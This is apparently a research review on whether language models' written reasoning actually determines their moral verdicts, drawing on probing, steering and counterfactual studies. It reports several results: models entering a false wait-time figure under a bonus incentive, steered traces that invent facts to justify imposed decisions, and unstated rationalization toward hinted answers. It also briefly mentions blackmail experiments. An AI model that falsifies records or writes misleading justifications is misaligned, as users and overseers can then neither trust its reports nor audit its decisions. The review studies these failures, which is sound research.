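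The request to deliberate may also account for part of the effect. In many of the cases where deliberation changed the recommendation, the request had already changed it before the model wrote anything. Perhaps being asked to think carefully suggests to a model that the user wants a conscientious answer. Another part of the effect comes from the order of the options. Models favoured whichever option came last, deliberation weakened this bias, and honesty rose more when the deceptive option was last. But honesty generally rose in the other order too, so the order of the options can't explain the whole effect.

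The arguments themselves remain a plausible cause of the shift toward honesty. Reasons for honesty could make it more likely overall, even if a reader can't tell which traces will end in deception. Yuan and colleagues found that the dilemmas where deliberation replaced deception with honesty overlapped little between models (an average of 0.17 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap). They infer that the effect depends more on each model's internal space than on the dilemma. But the low overlap could also arise because different models write different arguments about the same dilemma.

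One way to separate these explanations is to have the model write a text that is as long as its reasoning but contains no deliberation. If only movement through the space mattered, that text should help about as much as the reasoning does.

### Moral deliberation compared with a restatement

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a control of this kind, with different models and a broader set of choices. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital and has to enter its average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. The hospital earns a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. In one conversation the model answers what Dana should do, and in a separate one it plays Dana and chooses. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered that Dana should enter the true figure, but as Dana it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

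In the scenarios where OLMo-3's own choices showed signs of pressure, it usually acted against its judgment in 19% of cases with the incentive and 10% without it. Of the five models Reblitz-Richardson compared, only OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a clear gap due to the incentive across the full set of scenarios.

Both models then had up to 512 tokens to write about what was at stake before acting. In the control, they had the same limit but restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Compared with restatement, moral deliberation lowered the probability of the rule-breaking option by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo-3 (95% interval 3.7 to 11.7) and 35.0 points in Llama (30.7 to 39.5). This moved both models' choices towards what the models had judged right.

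Without the restatement control, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model that deliberates produces more text, performs more computation and answers further from the sentence about the bonus than one that chooses immediately. Any of these differences could change its choice even if the moral content had no effect. The restatement has all of these features, so the remaining difference must come from what the model was asked to write about or from what it wrote. A geometric account could explain this difference if moral text moves the model in a particular direction, but the content of the text would then matter.

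OLMo-3 rarely finished deliberating within the limit, so its lower rate of rule-breaking might have been a side effect of being cut off. Reblitz-Richardson therefore cut off the restatements in the same way. OLMo-3 then broke rules slightly more often after restatements, which widened the advantage of deliberation to 11.2 points. Llama finished 90% of its deliberations, and this control barely changed its result. The two models faced different scenarios, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable.

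Some of the effect required no argument. When OLMo-3's restatement began with one sentence naming the moral norm at stake, the probability of rule-breaking fell by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of deliberation, though the share could be anywhere from 18% to 64%. Deliberation also reduced rule-breaking by about the same proportion when there was no incentive. If Dana's reasoning attributed the honest entry to resisting the bonus, that explanation would be doubtful, because deliberation seems to encourage such choices even without a bonus.

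A further experiment tested whether deliberation shifts verdicts towards the rule or towards the people it usually protects. In 264 new scenarios, following an approval procedure would let a third party suffer a loss. The model could follow the procedure, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which would be too late to help. Deliberation made both models less likely to prevent the loss, by 7.6 points in OLMo-3 and 5.0 in Llama. OLMo-3 shifted towards following the procedure and Llama towards contacting the approver.

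GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, showed the same tendency. It broke the procedure to protect the third party in 140 of 258 scenarios when it had to choose immediately, but in only 65 after reasoning. Of the 44 choices that switched directly between following the procedure and breaking it, 42 switched to following it.

These scenarios also differ from the first set in other ways, such as length, so comparisons are uncertain. But they show how a reader could misidentify the main reason for a verdict. A trace might include the argument that Dana should report the true figure because patients depend on accurate records. If the same model lets people come to harm when a procedure requires it, the rule against false entries may have influenced the choice more than concern for the patients did.

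### Dependence on a particular reason

There is good evidence that a model will usually adopt the moral verdict of an argument placed in its thinking section, even if it had chosen the opposite. There is also controlled evidence, from two fairly small models, that writing about the moral stakes changes choices more than writing an equally long description does. Neither result shows that a verdict depends on the particular reason the trace presents as decisive. The blackmail experiments come closest to testing this, and in them the stated concern for survival had very little effect.

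The same method could test the COVID answer. A researcher would stop the trace just before the sentence about the poorest households, sample many continuations and keep those that never mention those households. Suppose the original trace leads to free tests 95% of the time, and these continuations only 60%. Then the sentence probably mattered, though the continuations without it might also differ in other ways. If the figure stayed at 95%, the sentence would have been unnecessary. Other reasons in the trace might have been enough, or the model might have settled on free tests before it wrote any reasons.

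## Whether the verdict is settled before the reasoning is written

A verdict may stay the same when the trace is changed because it was fixed before the model began writing. In this case, called early commitment, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt determines the verdict, whichever of its likely traces it then writes. A leaning only makes one verdict more probable, and deliberation can still overturn it.

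Repeated sampling can rule out early commitment on a given dilemma. The internal state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so it is the same in every run. If the model recommends free COVID tests in 60 of 100 runs and selling them in 40, that state did not fix the verdict, and predictions based on it would be right at most about 60% of the time. But a unanimous result does not establish commitment. A model might multiply 17 by 24 step by step in its trace and get 408 every time, even if its internal state did not contain the answer before it started. Researchers therefore look for the decision in the internal state. Most of their experiments so far have used tasks with no moral content.

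### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. For a decision with two options it computes

ŷ = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights learned from examples, and σ is the logistic function, so ŷ is a probability. To study timing, researchers take h from just before the first token of the trace and label each example with the decision that the model eventually made. They then test the probe on new examples. The usual score, the AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

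A high probe score shows that the activations contain information that predicts the decision, but not that the model uses it. It may not even show that the model has already reached a decision, because the prompt's wording can be enough to predict the answer. If a prompt asks whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, a probe that detected only the pleasant wording would predict "yes", even if the model worked out its answer in the trace. A classifier given only the words of the prompt is therefore a useful control. A low score doesn't rule out an early decision, since the activations may encode it in a form that the probe cannot extract.

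Activation steering tests whether the information has an effect. Researchers average the activations that precede "yes" decisions and those that precede "no" decisions, and take the difference, v = μ₊ − μ₋. They then add a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

If this changes more decisions than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, then the direction v influences the decision. It is harder to tell when it does so, because in both steering experiments described below, the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote its trace and its answer. A decision could change because the trace changed, or because the push directly affected the final word.

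### Decisions that probes find in advance

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call an external tool or reply without one. Before the first token of the reasoning trace, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of those four cases. These early predictions matched the probe's predictions at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models were at least leaning toward a decision before the trace began, but the trace may still have overturned some decisions.

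Steering at full strength changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. (The paper's summary gives the range as 7% to 79%.) A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it wrote a reasoning trace: on one benchmark, steering it towards a tool call changed 62% of decisions with a trace and 29% without. It is not obvious why writing a trace would roughly double the effect if the decision were already complete. Some of the steering probably worked through the text, although a longer text also gives the researchers more tokens to steer.

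The steered traces often justified the new decision. In one example, the user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Qwen normally explains that it can't play music. Under steering, it writes that the user may want the song, that the tool is for volume, and that the correct action is therefore to set the volume to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other models classify such changes. The two models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's switches to a tool call on that benchmark, and in 53 of these the trace contained invented facts, values or user intentions. When the researchers steered away from tool calls, the most common result was longer hesitation, in 18 of 27 switches.

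The task makes invention likely. Models often decline to call a tool because no suitable one exists or a detail is missing, and a model arguing for the call anyway has to work around that problem. The experiment shows that a model can write support for a decision imposed on it. It is weaker evidence that, when nobody interferes, models write their reasoning to support a decision they have already made.

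Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied something closer to moral judgment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They tested five ordinary models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four yes-or-no tasks. In one of these, Social Chemistry, the model judges whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate. The table shows how well linear probes predicted the answer before the trace was written, and how often the answer changed when the researchers altered the trace in 50 correctly answered cases per model and task.

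| Task | AUC before the trace | Changed when dots replaced the trace | Changed when the trace implied the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where writing a trace improved the models' accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, rose from 65% to 90%. On Social Chemistry, four of the five models were slightly less accurate with a trace. This fits the idea that models settle on an answer before writing the trace when they don't need to work it out.

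The last two columns distinguish a leaning from a commitment. On anachronisms, the models rarely needed the trace to reach their answer, but a trace that implied the opposite usually changed it. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but open to revision, which makes it a strong leaning. The answers on Social Chemistry look more like commitments, since the models kept most of them even when the trace implied the opposite. But most actions in that task are easy to judge, and the probes' near-perfect performance may depend a good deal on how the action is worded.

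On every task, steering changed answers more often than random pushes of the same size. Cox and colleagues argue that the resulting traces were too well organised to come from a general breakdown in reasoning, but when they had a model classify 200 of them, 108 had false premises that also failed to support the new answer. Another 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 47 used a false premise that did. In one of the coherent traces, from Social Chemistry, a small Qwen model that had judged "telling on people" inappropriate described it after steering as whistleblowing, which protects others, and approved. The classifier counted this as a false premise, but plenty of people would accept the argument, and on moral questions it is much harder to tell a fabricated reason from a different opinion.

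Probes can also predict whether a model will switch to a hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, call reasoning motivated when a model switches to a hinted answer that it would not otherwise have given. They tested three models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects such as algebra and science, and used only traces that did not mention the hint. Non-linear probes applied before the trace began identified motivated cases with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. These early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small model that read the whole trace, at separating motivated cases from those where the tested model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano.

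An AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 falls well short of showing that the answer is already settled. The probe might be detecting that a question is hard for the model, and a model that is unsure is easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the switch. They also tracked how well a probe could recover the hinted option. For Qwen3-8B, with an expert's hint on general-knowledge questions, accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% near the end. The hint may therefore have some of its effect late in the trace, which would fit Macar and colleagues' finding that a hint's influence usually grows gradually.

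### Decisions that take shape in the trace

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found little sign of early commitment in a task where Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning trace began, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, barely better than the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the trace, then reached 0.976 at the end. When the researchers trained the same model to decide without a trace, the probe reached 0.997 at the end of the prompt, so it can detect an early decision in this model when there is one.

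The probe did detect the kind of situation early. Each conversation contained one of five types of gap, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. Before the trace, a probe identified the type 51% of the time, against about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the trace, its accuracy had fallen to 34%. The model seems to represent the situation first and settle on a response later. These results come from shortened conversations. With full ones, Mendi and Bent also found a modest early signal of the decision, so the pattern is not universal even within this task.

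They also altered the traces. Cutting a trace off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of equal length changed 40.3%. Without its usual reasoning, this model speaks at almost every opportunity, so any disruption to the trace pushes it towards speaking. The 27.7% figure alone is therefore weak evidence that the second half mattered. The difference between the two figures is a better measure of what the content contributes. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, a modest but reliable effect.

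Reasoning models may generally make more of the decision during the trace. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They attribute this to training, which rewards these models for answers reached through a trace and so makes the answers depend more on it. Yet Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict the same model's tool calls before its trace began. How much is decided before the trace seems to depend at least as much on the type of decision as on the type of model.

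A successful probe can also detect something other than a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out that a model names several candidate answers in its trace as it compares them, and that the activations just before each name must help to produce it. They gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidates and examined the activations at the token before the model first named a wrong one. One probe on these activations identified the upcoming candidate in 96.6% of cases, while another identified the model's final answer in only 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to identify only just before the model wrote it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before to 86% one token before.

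In a trace about COVID tests, a probe placed just before the word "sell" might therefore indicate selling even if the model was about to reject the idea. The sharp rise at the end of the *Why2Speak* traces could also come partly from the decision being the next thing the model would write. Probes at the end of the prompt are less prone to this problem, because a trace rarely opens with the verdict, but they can still detect the argument the model is about to write. For example, the state at the end of the prompt might reliably produce a trace about the poorest households, which then produces the verdict. The probe would predict the verdict even though the trace was a necessary step in reaching it.

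Han, Kim and Jeon also report the opposite result. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, probes within the trace beat the baseline by 63 percentage points when identifying the final answer, but by only 23 when identifying the option about to appear. The probes could identify the final answer even before the model had written any option letter. The model, the task and the probe all differed from the first experiment, so the researchers can't say what reversed the result. Still, the problem they found doesn't explain every case in which a probe identifies the final answer early.

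A small study by Jo (2026), *Committed Before Reasoning*, illustrates how a model can lean towards one answer and then give another. Qwen3-8B had to say whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. It recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there. Jo examined its activations using a second language model, trained to answer questions about another model's activations, rather than a probe. Just before the recommendation, this second model's reading was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of 6 that ended in driving, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. The readings would therefore have predicted the wrong recommendation in most of the driving runs, though six runs are very few.

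### Why contested dilemmas may be different

No study seems to have used probes to find out when a model settles its verdict on a contested moral dilemma, so the best evidence on timing is behavioural. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) applies linear probes to moral reasoning, but uses them to detect the ethical framework at each step.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking switched on and with it off or at its lowest setting, three times each. Thinking changed the majority verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. We would expect such small changes if the models settled on their verdicts before reasoning, but a model could also reason its way to the verdict it would have given at once.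 Claude's figure means little because Claude used only 33 thinking tokens on average, compared with 2,639 for Qwen.

The changes were concentrated in scenarios where the models disagreed when they answered without thinking. There were 21 of these, a fifth of all the scenarios. In 14 of them the level of agreement was different with thinking, so at least one model must have changed its verdict. There were only about 25 changes in total, so more than half fell in these 21 scenarios. Some would have happened on a rerun, since a scenario can count as disputed because one model happened to give an unusual answer. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar pattern with posts about everyday quarrels: the less consistent a model was when it judged the same post repeatedly, the more often rewording changed its verdict, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model.

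A model can often retrieve a familiar fact, or a familiar moral judgment such as "cleaning is fine", without any written steps. On easy multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues (2026) could identify the final answer early in the trace. A dilemma that sets a duty to the poorest against benefits to millions has no such familiar answer, so a slight difference in what the model writes first could change the verdict. Two experiments also suggest that the written reasoning matters more in hard dilemmas. Contrary traces changed 10% to 38% of answers on Social Chemistry, but they reversed more than 80% of choices in the *MOREBENCH* dilemmas. The comparison is rough, because *MOREBENCH* used essays by experts and larger models, while Cox and colleagues made small edits to short traces.

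Even brief deliberation can change a model's choices. In Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios about breaking rules under pressure, as few as 64 tokens of moral deliberation lowered Llama's probability of breaking the rule by 20.5 percentage points, though the same limit had no clear effect on OLMo-3. Those choices were therefore not fixed before Llama began deliberating, unless the request to deliberate was enough to change them.

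However, a dilemma that divides people need not be a close call for a model. GPT-5.2 chose the larger group in over 95% of Blandfort and colleagues' uncued comparisons, and a word such as "humanitarian" in the prompt might be enough to decide the COVID case. An average over many scenarios would hide the difference between clear and contested cases. A probe that is always right on 90 clear cases and guesses on 10 contested ones is still right about 95% of the time. A useful experiment would therefore sample many traces for each dilemma to see how often the verdict varies, and report each dilemma's results separately.

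### A trace that is idle but accurate

If a model settles on a verdict before it writes its trace, the trace plays no part in producing the verdict, but it can still be accurate, as a post-hoc explanation can be. For example, if the model had already reached its verdict on free tests because the poorest were excluded, a trace that gave this reason would be accurate.

Mendi and Bent tried to find out whether the reason in a trace, as distinct from the verdict, was present before the trace was written. They took 89 conversations in which the type of gap named in Qwen's trace differed from the type recorded in the dataset. Before the trace, the probe's prediction matched the type the model would later name in 26% of cases and the recorded type in 35%, a difference that chance could explain. After the trace, it matched the named type in 40% and the recorded type in 20%, but the model had already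 written its reason by then, so the probe may have recovered it from the text. The categories were also hard to apply, since two people who labelled the traces agreed only 38% of the time. The results do not support the idea that the stated reason was present before the trace, but they are too weak to rule it out.

Changing the dilemma would be a better test for a moral verdict. A researcher could train a probe to predict the model's verdicts in many versions of the COVID case, then add the vouchers that cover the charge for poor households. If the probe's prediction at the end of the prompt moved from free tests to selling, and the model's verdict moved with it, the exclusion of the poorest was probably influencing the verdict before the model wrote about it. If the prediction stayed at free tests until the researcher deleted the word "humanitarian", the trace would have given the wrong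 reason for the verdict and had no effect on it.

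## What it shows when a model names and weighs ethical theories

A model that weighs consequentialism against deontology in its answer about the COVID tests may do up to three things with each theory. It mentions the theory if it names the theory or gives a reason typical of it. It applies the theory correctly if the theory supports the option it is cited for. It bases its verdict on the theory if it would have given a different verdict had the theory supported another option.

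A text can do any of these without the others. The invented answer mentions consequentialism but may misapply it, since a consequentialist could well favour free tests. A model that misreads deontology as a ban on all medical charges might recommend free tests because of that misreading. Another model might write an accurate paragraph about Kant but reach its verdict through a habit of choosing whatever the prompt calls humanitarian.

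Readers can see from the text whether a model mentions a theory, and a philosopher can check whether the model has applied it correctly. To find out whether the theory decided the verdict, a researcher has to change the facts that matter to that theory or its rivals. Suppose the researcher raises the number of people better tests would help from millions to hundreds of millions and changes nothing else. If the model now recommends selling, its earlier verdict did not rest on a duty that holds whatever the outcome, though it may have rested on a duty that large benefits can outweigh.

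Even the ability to apply a principle is hard to measure. RIET Lab built a small benchmark that tests whether models can reason from a moral principle to a verdict. Twelve frontier models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of the poor performance was due to the output format and the framing of the task.

### How researchers label theories in a text

Some researchers label each reason in a text with a theory, as Samway and colleagues did with their 16 rationales. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An had the model GPT-OSS-120B divide 100 points among five theories for each step of a trace. The theories were Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism and Gauthier's contractarianism. Virtue ethics holds that the right act is what a person of good character would do. Contractualism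 tests acts against principles that nobody could reasonably reject, while contractarianism tests them against rules that self-interested people would agree to in a bargain.

The same consideration can belong to several theories. If a fee for a test shuts out the poorest people, a utilitarian can object that they would gain most from the test, a deontologist that there is a duty to help them, a virtue ethicist that the fee is callous, and a contractualist that the poorest have the strongest complaint against it. If a model writes only that the fee shuts out the poorest, its sentence fits all four theories equally well, and the scorer has to guess or split the points.

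The labels therefore depend on how the researchers define the theories. In a pilot study with six OpenAI models, Huang, Kwak and An defined contractualism as concern for relationships, empathy and the vulnerable, which they admit is closer to care ethics than to Scanlon's theory. Contractualism was the most common label for the final step of the reasoning, at 35.5%. In the main study, which defined contractualism as Scanlon does, it did not have the highest average score at any step for any model. Most of the models also differed between the two studies, so the definitions may not explain the whole change.

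The researchers also rescored the main study's traces with broader categories, including care ethics, and gave each theory its own score from 0 to 100. The leading theory changed in three of the 12 combinations of model and step. At the third step, GPT-5's traces averaged more than 50 on all five theories.

### Theories that change from step to step

In the main study, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judged 1,200 short scenarios. They were prompted to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, and then integrate the analysis. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55% to 58% of moves from one step to the next, and stayed the same throughout in only 16% to 18% of traces. Utilitarianism had the highest average score at the third step in all three models, perhaps because models asked for several perspectives tend to compare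 costs and benefits.

Huang, Kwak and An interpret these changes as organised deliberation that integrates several theories. Their main evidence is an experiment in which six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios. The models worked with or without the step-by-step format, and either chose their own theories or used one the researchers assigned. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the benchmarks' labels.

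| Format | Models chose their theories | Researchers imposed one theory |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The step-by-step format helped only when models could choose their theories. However, the figures for an imposed theory are averages over all five, so they don't show how well the best single theory would have done. Benchmark labels also record what their makers or annotators judged right, so a model that applies act utilitarianism strictly may reject a common-sense verdict and be marked wrong. The fall from 60.8% to 53.4% might therefore mean that imposed theories did decide some verdicts. To check, the researchers would have to compare the verdicts with what each theory implies.

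A more modest reading is that the changes of theory are mostly a product of the labels. The leading theory received 36 points on average, when an even split would give each theory 20, and it received more than 50 in only 8% of steps. With a lead this small, another theory can easily overtake it. In one scenario, somebody asks for help picking up the towels on the bathroom floor and is told that there are no towels there. GPT-5 had to judge whether this reply was a reasonable excuse.

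| Step | GPT-5's reasoning, in brief | Leading theory | Next highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honesty has to be balanced against a duty to be helpful | Deontology, 35 | Virtue ethics, 25 |
| 2 | The reply corrects a mistake and prevents a pointless action | Utilitarianism, 30 | Deontology, 25 |
| 3 | Offering other help keeps up cooperation | Contractualism, 35 | Deontology and virtue ethics, 20 each |
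| 4 | The excuse is truthful, though an offer of other help would be considerate | Deontology, 30 | Utilitarianism, 25 |

This trace counts as changing theory at every step, but a reader would probably see one simple argument, that nobody can pick up towels that aren't there. Classifying a trace as keeping to one theory can be just as fragile. In a GPT-5 trace that the researchers present this way, deontology and utilitarianism were tied at three of the four steps.

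Huang, Kwak and An also measured how evenly the points were spread across the theories in each trace, and found 93% to 94% of the maximum entropy. They take this as a sign of real engagement with several theories rather than noise. But a scorer that could not tell the theories apart would also spread its points evenly, so high entropy does not show which reading is right.

The labels are not pure noise, though. If four theories led 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of steps, and each step's leader were independent of the last, the leader would change 70% of the time. Only about 3.5% of traces would keep the same leader throughout, but the researchers found that 16% to 18% did. The scorer can also recognise a theory when the text keeps to it. When the researchers told models to use only utilitarianism, that theory received 76.5 points on average and led 96% of steps. The near-even scores for ordinary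 traces therefore probably reflect the text, which either combines theories or gives reasons that several of them share.

Human checks don't show which is the case. The annotators' scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scoring model's, where 1 means identical proportions. Similarity can be higher than that even when two sets of scores disagree about which theory leads. For example, scores of 35, 25, 15, 15 and 10 have a similarity of 0.96 with scores of 25, 35, 15, 15 and 10. The annotators also judged changes of theory to be logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgements, while the scoring model rated almost none as justified. Its average score on this measure was about 0.19, but that includes traces without any change, which automatically received 1. Without them, the average falls to between 0.01 and 0.03.

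One result connects the labels with later verdicts. The researchers took 40 traces, argued against each verdict in three ways, and asked the model whether its judgement had changed. It reported at least some change in 88% of attempts when the theory had varied across the trace and in 68% when it had not. The difference was largest for arguments about good consequences, where the figures were 80% and 40%. Perhaps a model that has reasoned from duty throughout is less likely to change its verdict in response to an appeal to outcomes. But traces may also keep to one theory because the case is clear, and the verdict in a clear case would be harder to change whatever the theory.

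The labels seem to reflect real differences in emphasis, but a change of label is weak evidence that a model has moved from one theory to another. Neither reading settles whether a theory decided the verdict, because a model could combine five theories in its text and base its verdict on none of them.

### Mature moral language and moral ventriloquism

Other researchers classify moral reasoning by its maturity rather than by the ethical theory it uses. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages. At stages 1 and 2 they reason about punishment and self-interest, at stages 3 and 4 about social expectations and rules, and at stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles such as rights and the social contract.

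Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. A judge model assigned a stage of moral reasoning to each of more than 600 responses and placed 86% of them at stages 5 and 6. The researchers estimate that only about 20% of human reasoning reaches those stages and that half is at stage 4. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher raised the average stage slightly, from 5.20 to 5.61, but the effect of the prompt was not statistically significant.

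The researchers also compared the stage of the reasoning with the action the model chose. The association was fairly strong, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models gave reasoning at stages 5 and 6 and chose actions that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen reasoning model.

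Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that this language normally reflects. They call this moral ventriloquism, and concede that their argument may be partly circular. Companies train models to respect rights and avoid harm, and answers that use this vocabulary are scored at the highest stages, so high scores may show only that the training and the scoring favor the same language.

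A high stage is weak evidence of ventriloquism for another reason. Children reach abstract principles late because they have to develop the ability to use them. A language model learns from the writing of adults, including philosophers, and need not pass through the stages in order. Its reasoning could resemble a philosopher's from the start and still drive its verdicts. The human baseline is also uncertain. The researchers cite the Moral Machine as one source for it, but that experiment collected choices about accidents without recording the reasons for them.

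The researchers emphasize that models stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, which they say genuine reasoning would not produce. This consistency does not mean that the models ignored the differences between the cases, because two responses can share a stage and have little else in common. For example, an argument that Heinz may steal because life matters more than property and an argument that a doctor must tell a patient the truth out of respect for the patient's autonomy might both count as stage 6.

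The mismatches between reasoning and action are more relevant, since a text that argues for one action and ends in another is hard to call faithful. But Kohlberg's stages are a poor way to find these mismatches because they classify reasons rather than actions. A person at any stage can conclude that Heinz should steal the drug or that he shouldn't. A stage-6 argument for obeying the law is consistent with a decision to obey it, even if most people who make that decision reason at stage 4. Checking directly whether the argument agrees with the action would be a better test.

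The overall association, for its part, shows only agreement, which rationalization would produce too.

### The facsimile problem and comparisons with experts

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues raise a more general worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding, which they call the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them based on morally relevant considerations).

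*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes the problem as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. That contrast is too sharp, because someone who learns to reason from examples also reproduces patterns. What matters is whether the pattern extends correctly to new cases. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a facsimile as the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments. This description is easier to test, since a model with a stable commitment should still act on it when the wording changes.

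Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, explained its proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026). Models' training data probably includes the standard dilemmas and published commentary on them, so testing requires unfamiliar cases designed to be hard to guess correctly. Researchers should also vary details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, so a competent model's verdict should change with that detail but stay the same whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

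These tests measure what changes a model's verdict, so they come closer than any grading of its text to showing whether a theory determines that verdict. But a model could still be morally competent without explaining its verdicts faithfully. It could respond to exactly the right facts and then credit the wrong theory, much as Cushman and colleagues' participants distinguished intended harm from side effects without being able to state the distinction.

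Most research has not tested for competence in this sense. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' ethics and found that all but one scored verdicts, while 48% asked for justifications. Only 41% checked whether judgements were consistent across similar scenarios or repeated questions.

Studies that compare models with human experts are often more favourable to the models. In an early study reported by *Scientific American*, 900 people recruited online rated advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice by Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubted that crowds are good judges of such advice. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested separate skills, including identifying morally relevant features,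 weighting them and noticing when information is missing. Models matched or outperformed people under favourable conditions.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the low grades in *MOREBENCH* underestimate models. The experts had listed everything a good analysis should consider, while the models had simply answered the question, and a good answer need not include every consideration. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write their own lists of criteria for 100 dilemmas. Lists from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the experts had included, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers. Considerations that only the models listed outnumbered those that only the experts listed by at least 2.26 to 1.

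Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the experts' criteria were also too specific under the benchmark's own rules, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

This is a good reply to the claim that models overlook what matters in a dilemma, but it is less informative about how they weigh it. A Llama model with only three billion parameters covered 81% of the experts' considerations in its list, nearly as many as Gemini, though its ordinary answers covered 54%. Listing considerations seems to be easy for models of all sizes, and it tests little more than whether a model can mention them. Zhu and Lazar accept that organising considerations into a reasoned answer is a different task.

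Expert-level lists and preferred advice cannot solve the facsimile problem, because a perfect imitation would be rated just as highly. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. If they are right, a model could apply deontology as well as a philosopher and still choose on other grounds.

### How training could produce theories that do not decide

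Models first learn to predict human text, in which discussions of moral dilemmas often go through what a utilitarian and a Kantian would say before reaching a verdict. Many writers do base their verdict on these arguments, but others may have held it all along. A model trained on such text could therefore learn to derive its verdict from the theories, or only to name them before giving one.

Companies then train models on human or automated ratings of their answers. Kasat and colleagues argue that raters reward appeals to rights, universal principles and avoiding harm, so models learn to make them. Raters see only the text, so they can't tell whether a duty decided the verdict or the model added it for effect. If they find the duty persuasive, training will encourage the model to mention it in both cases.

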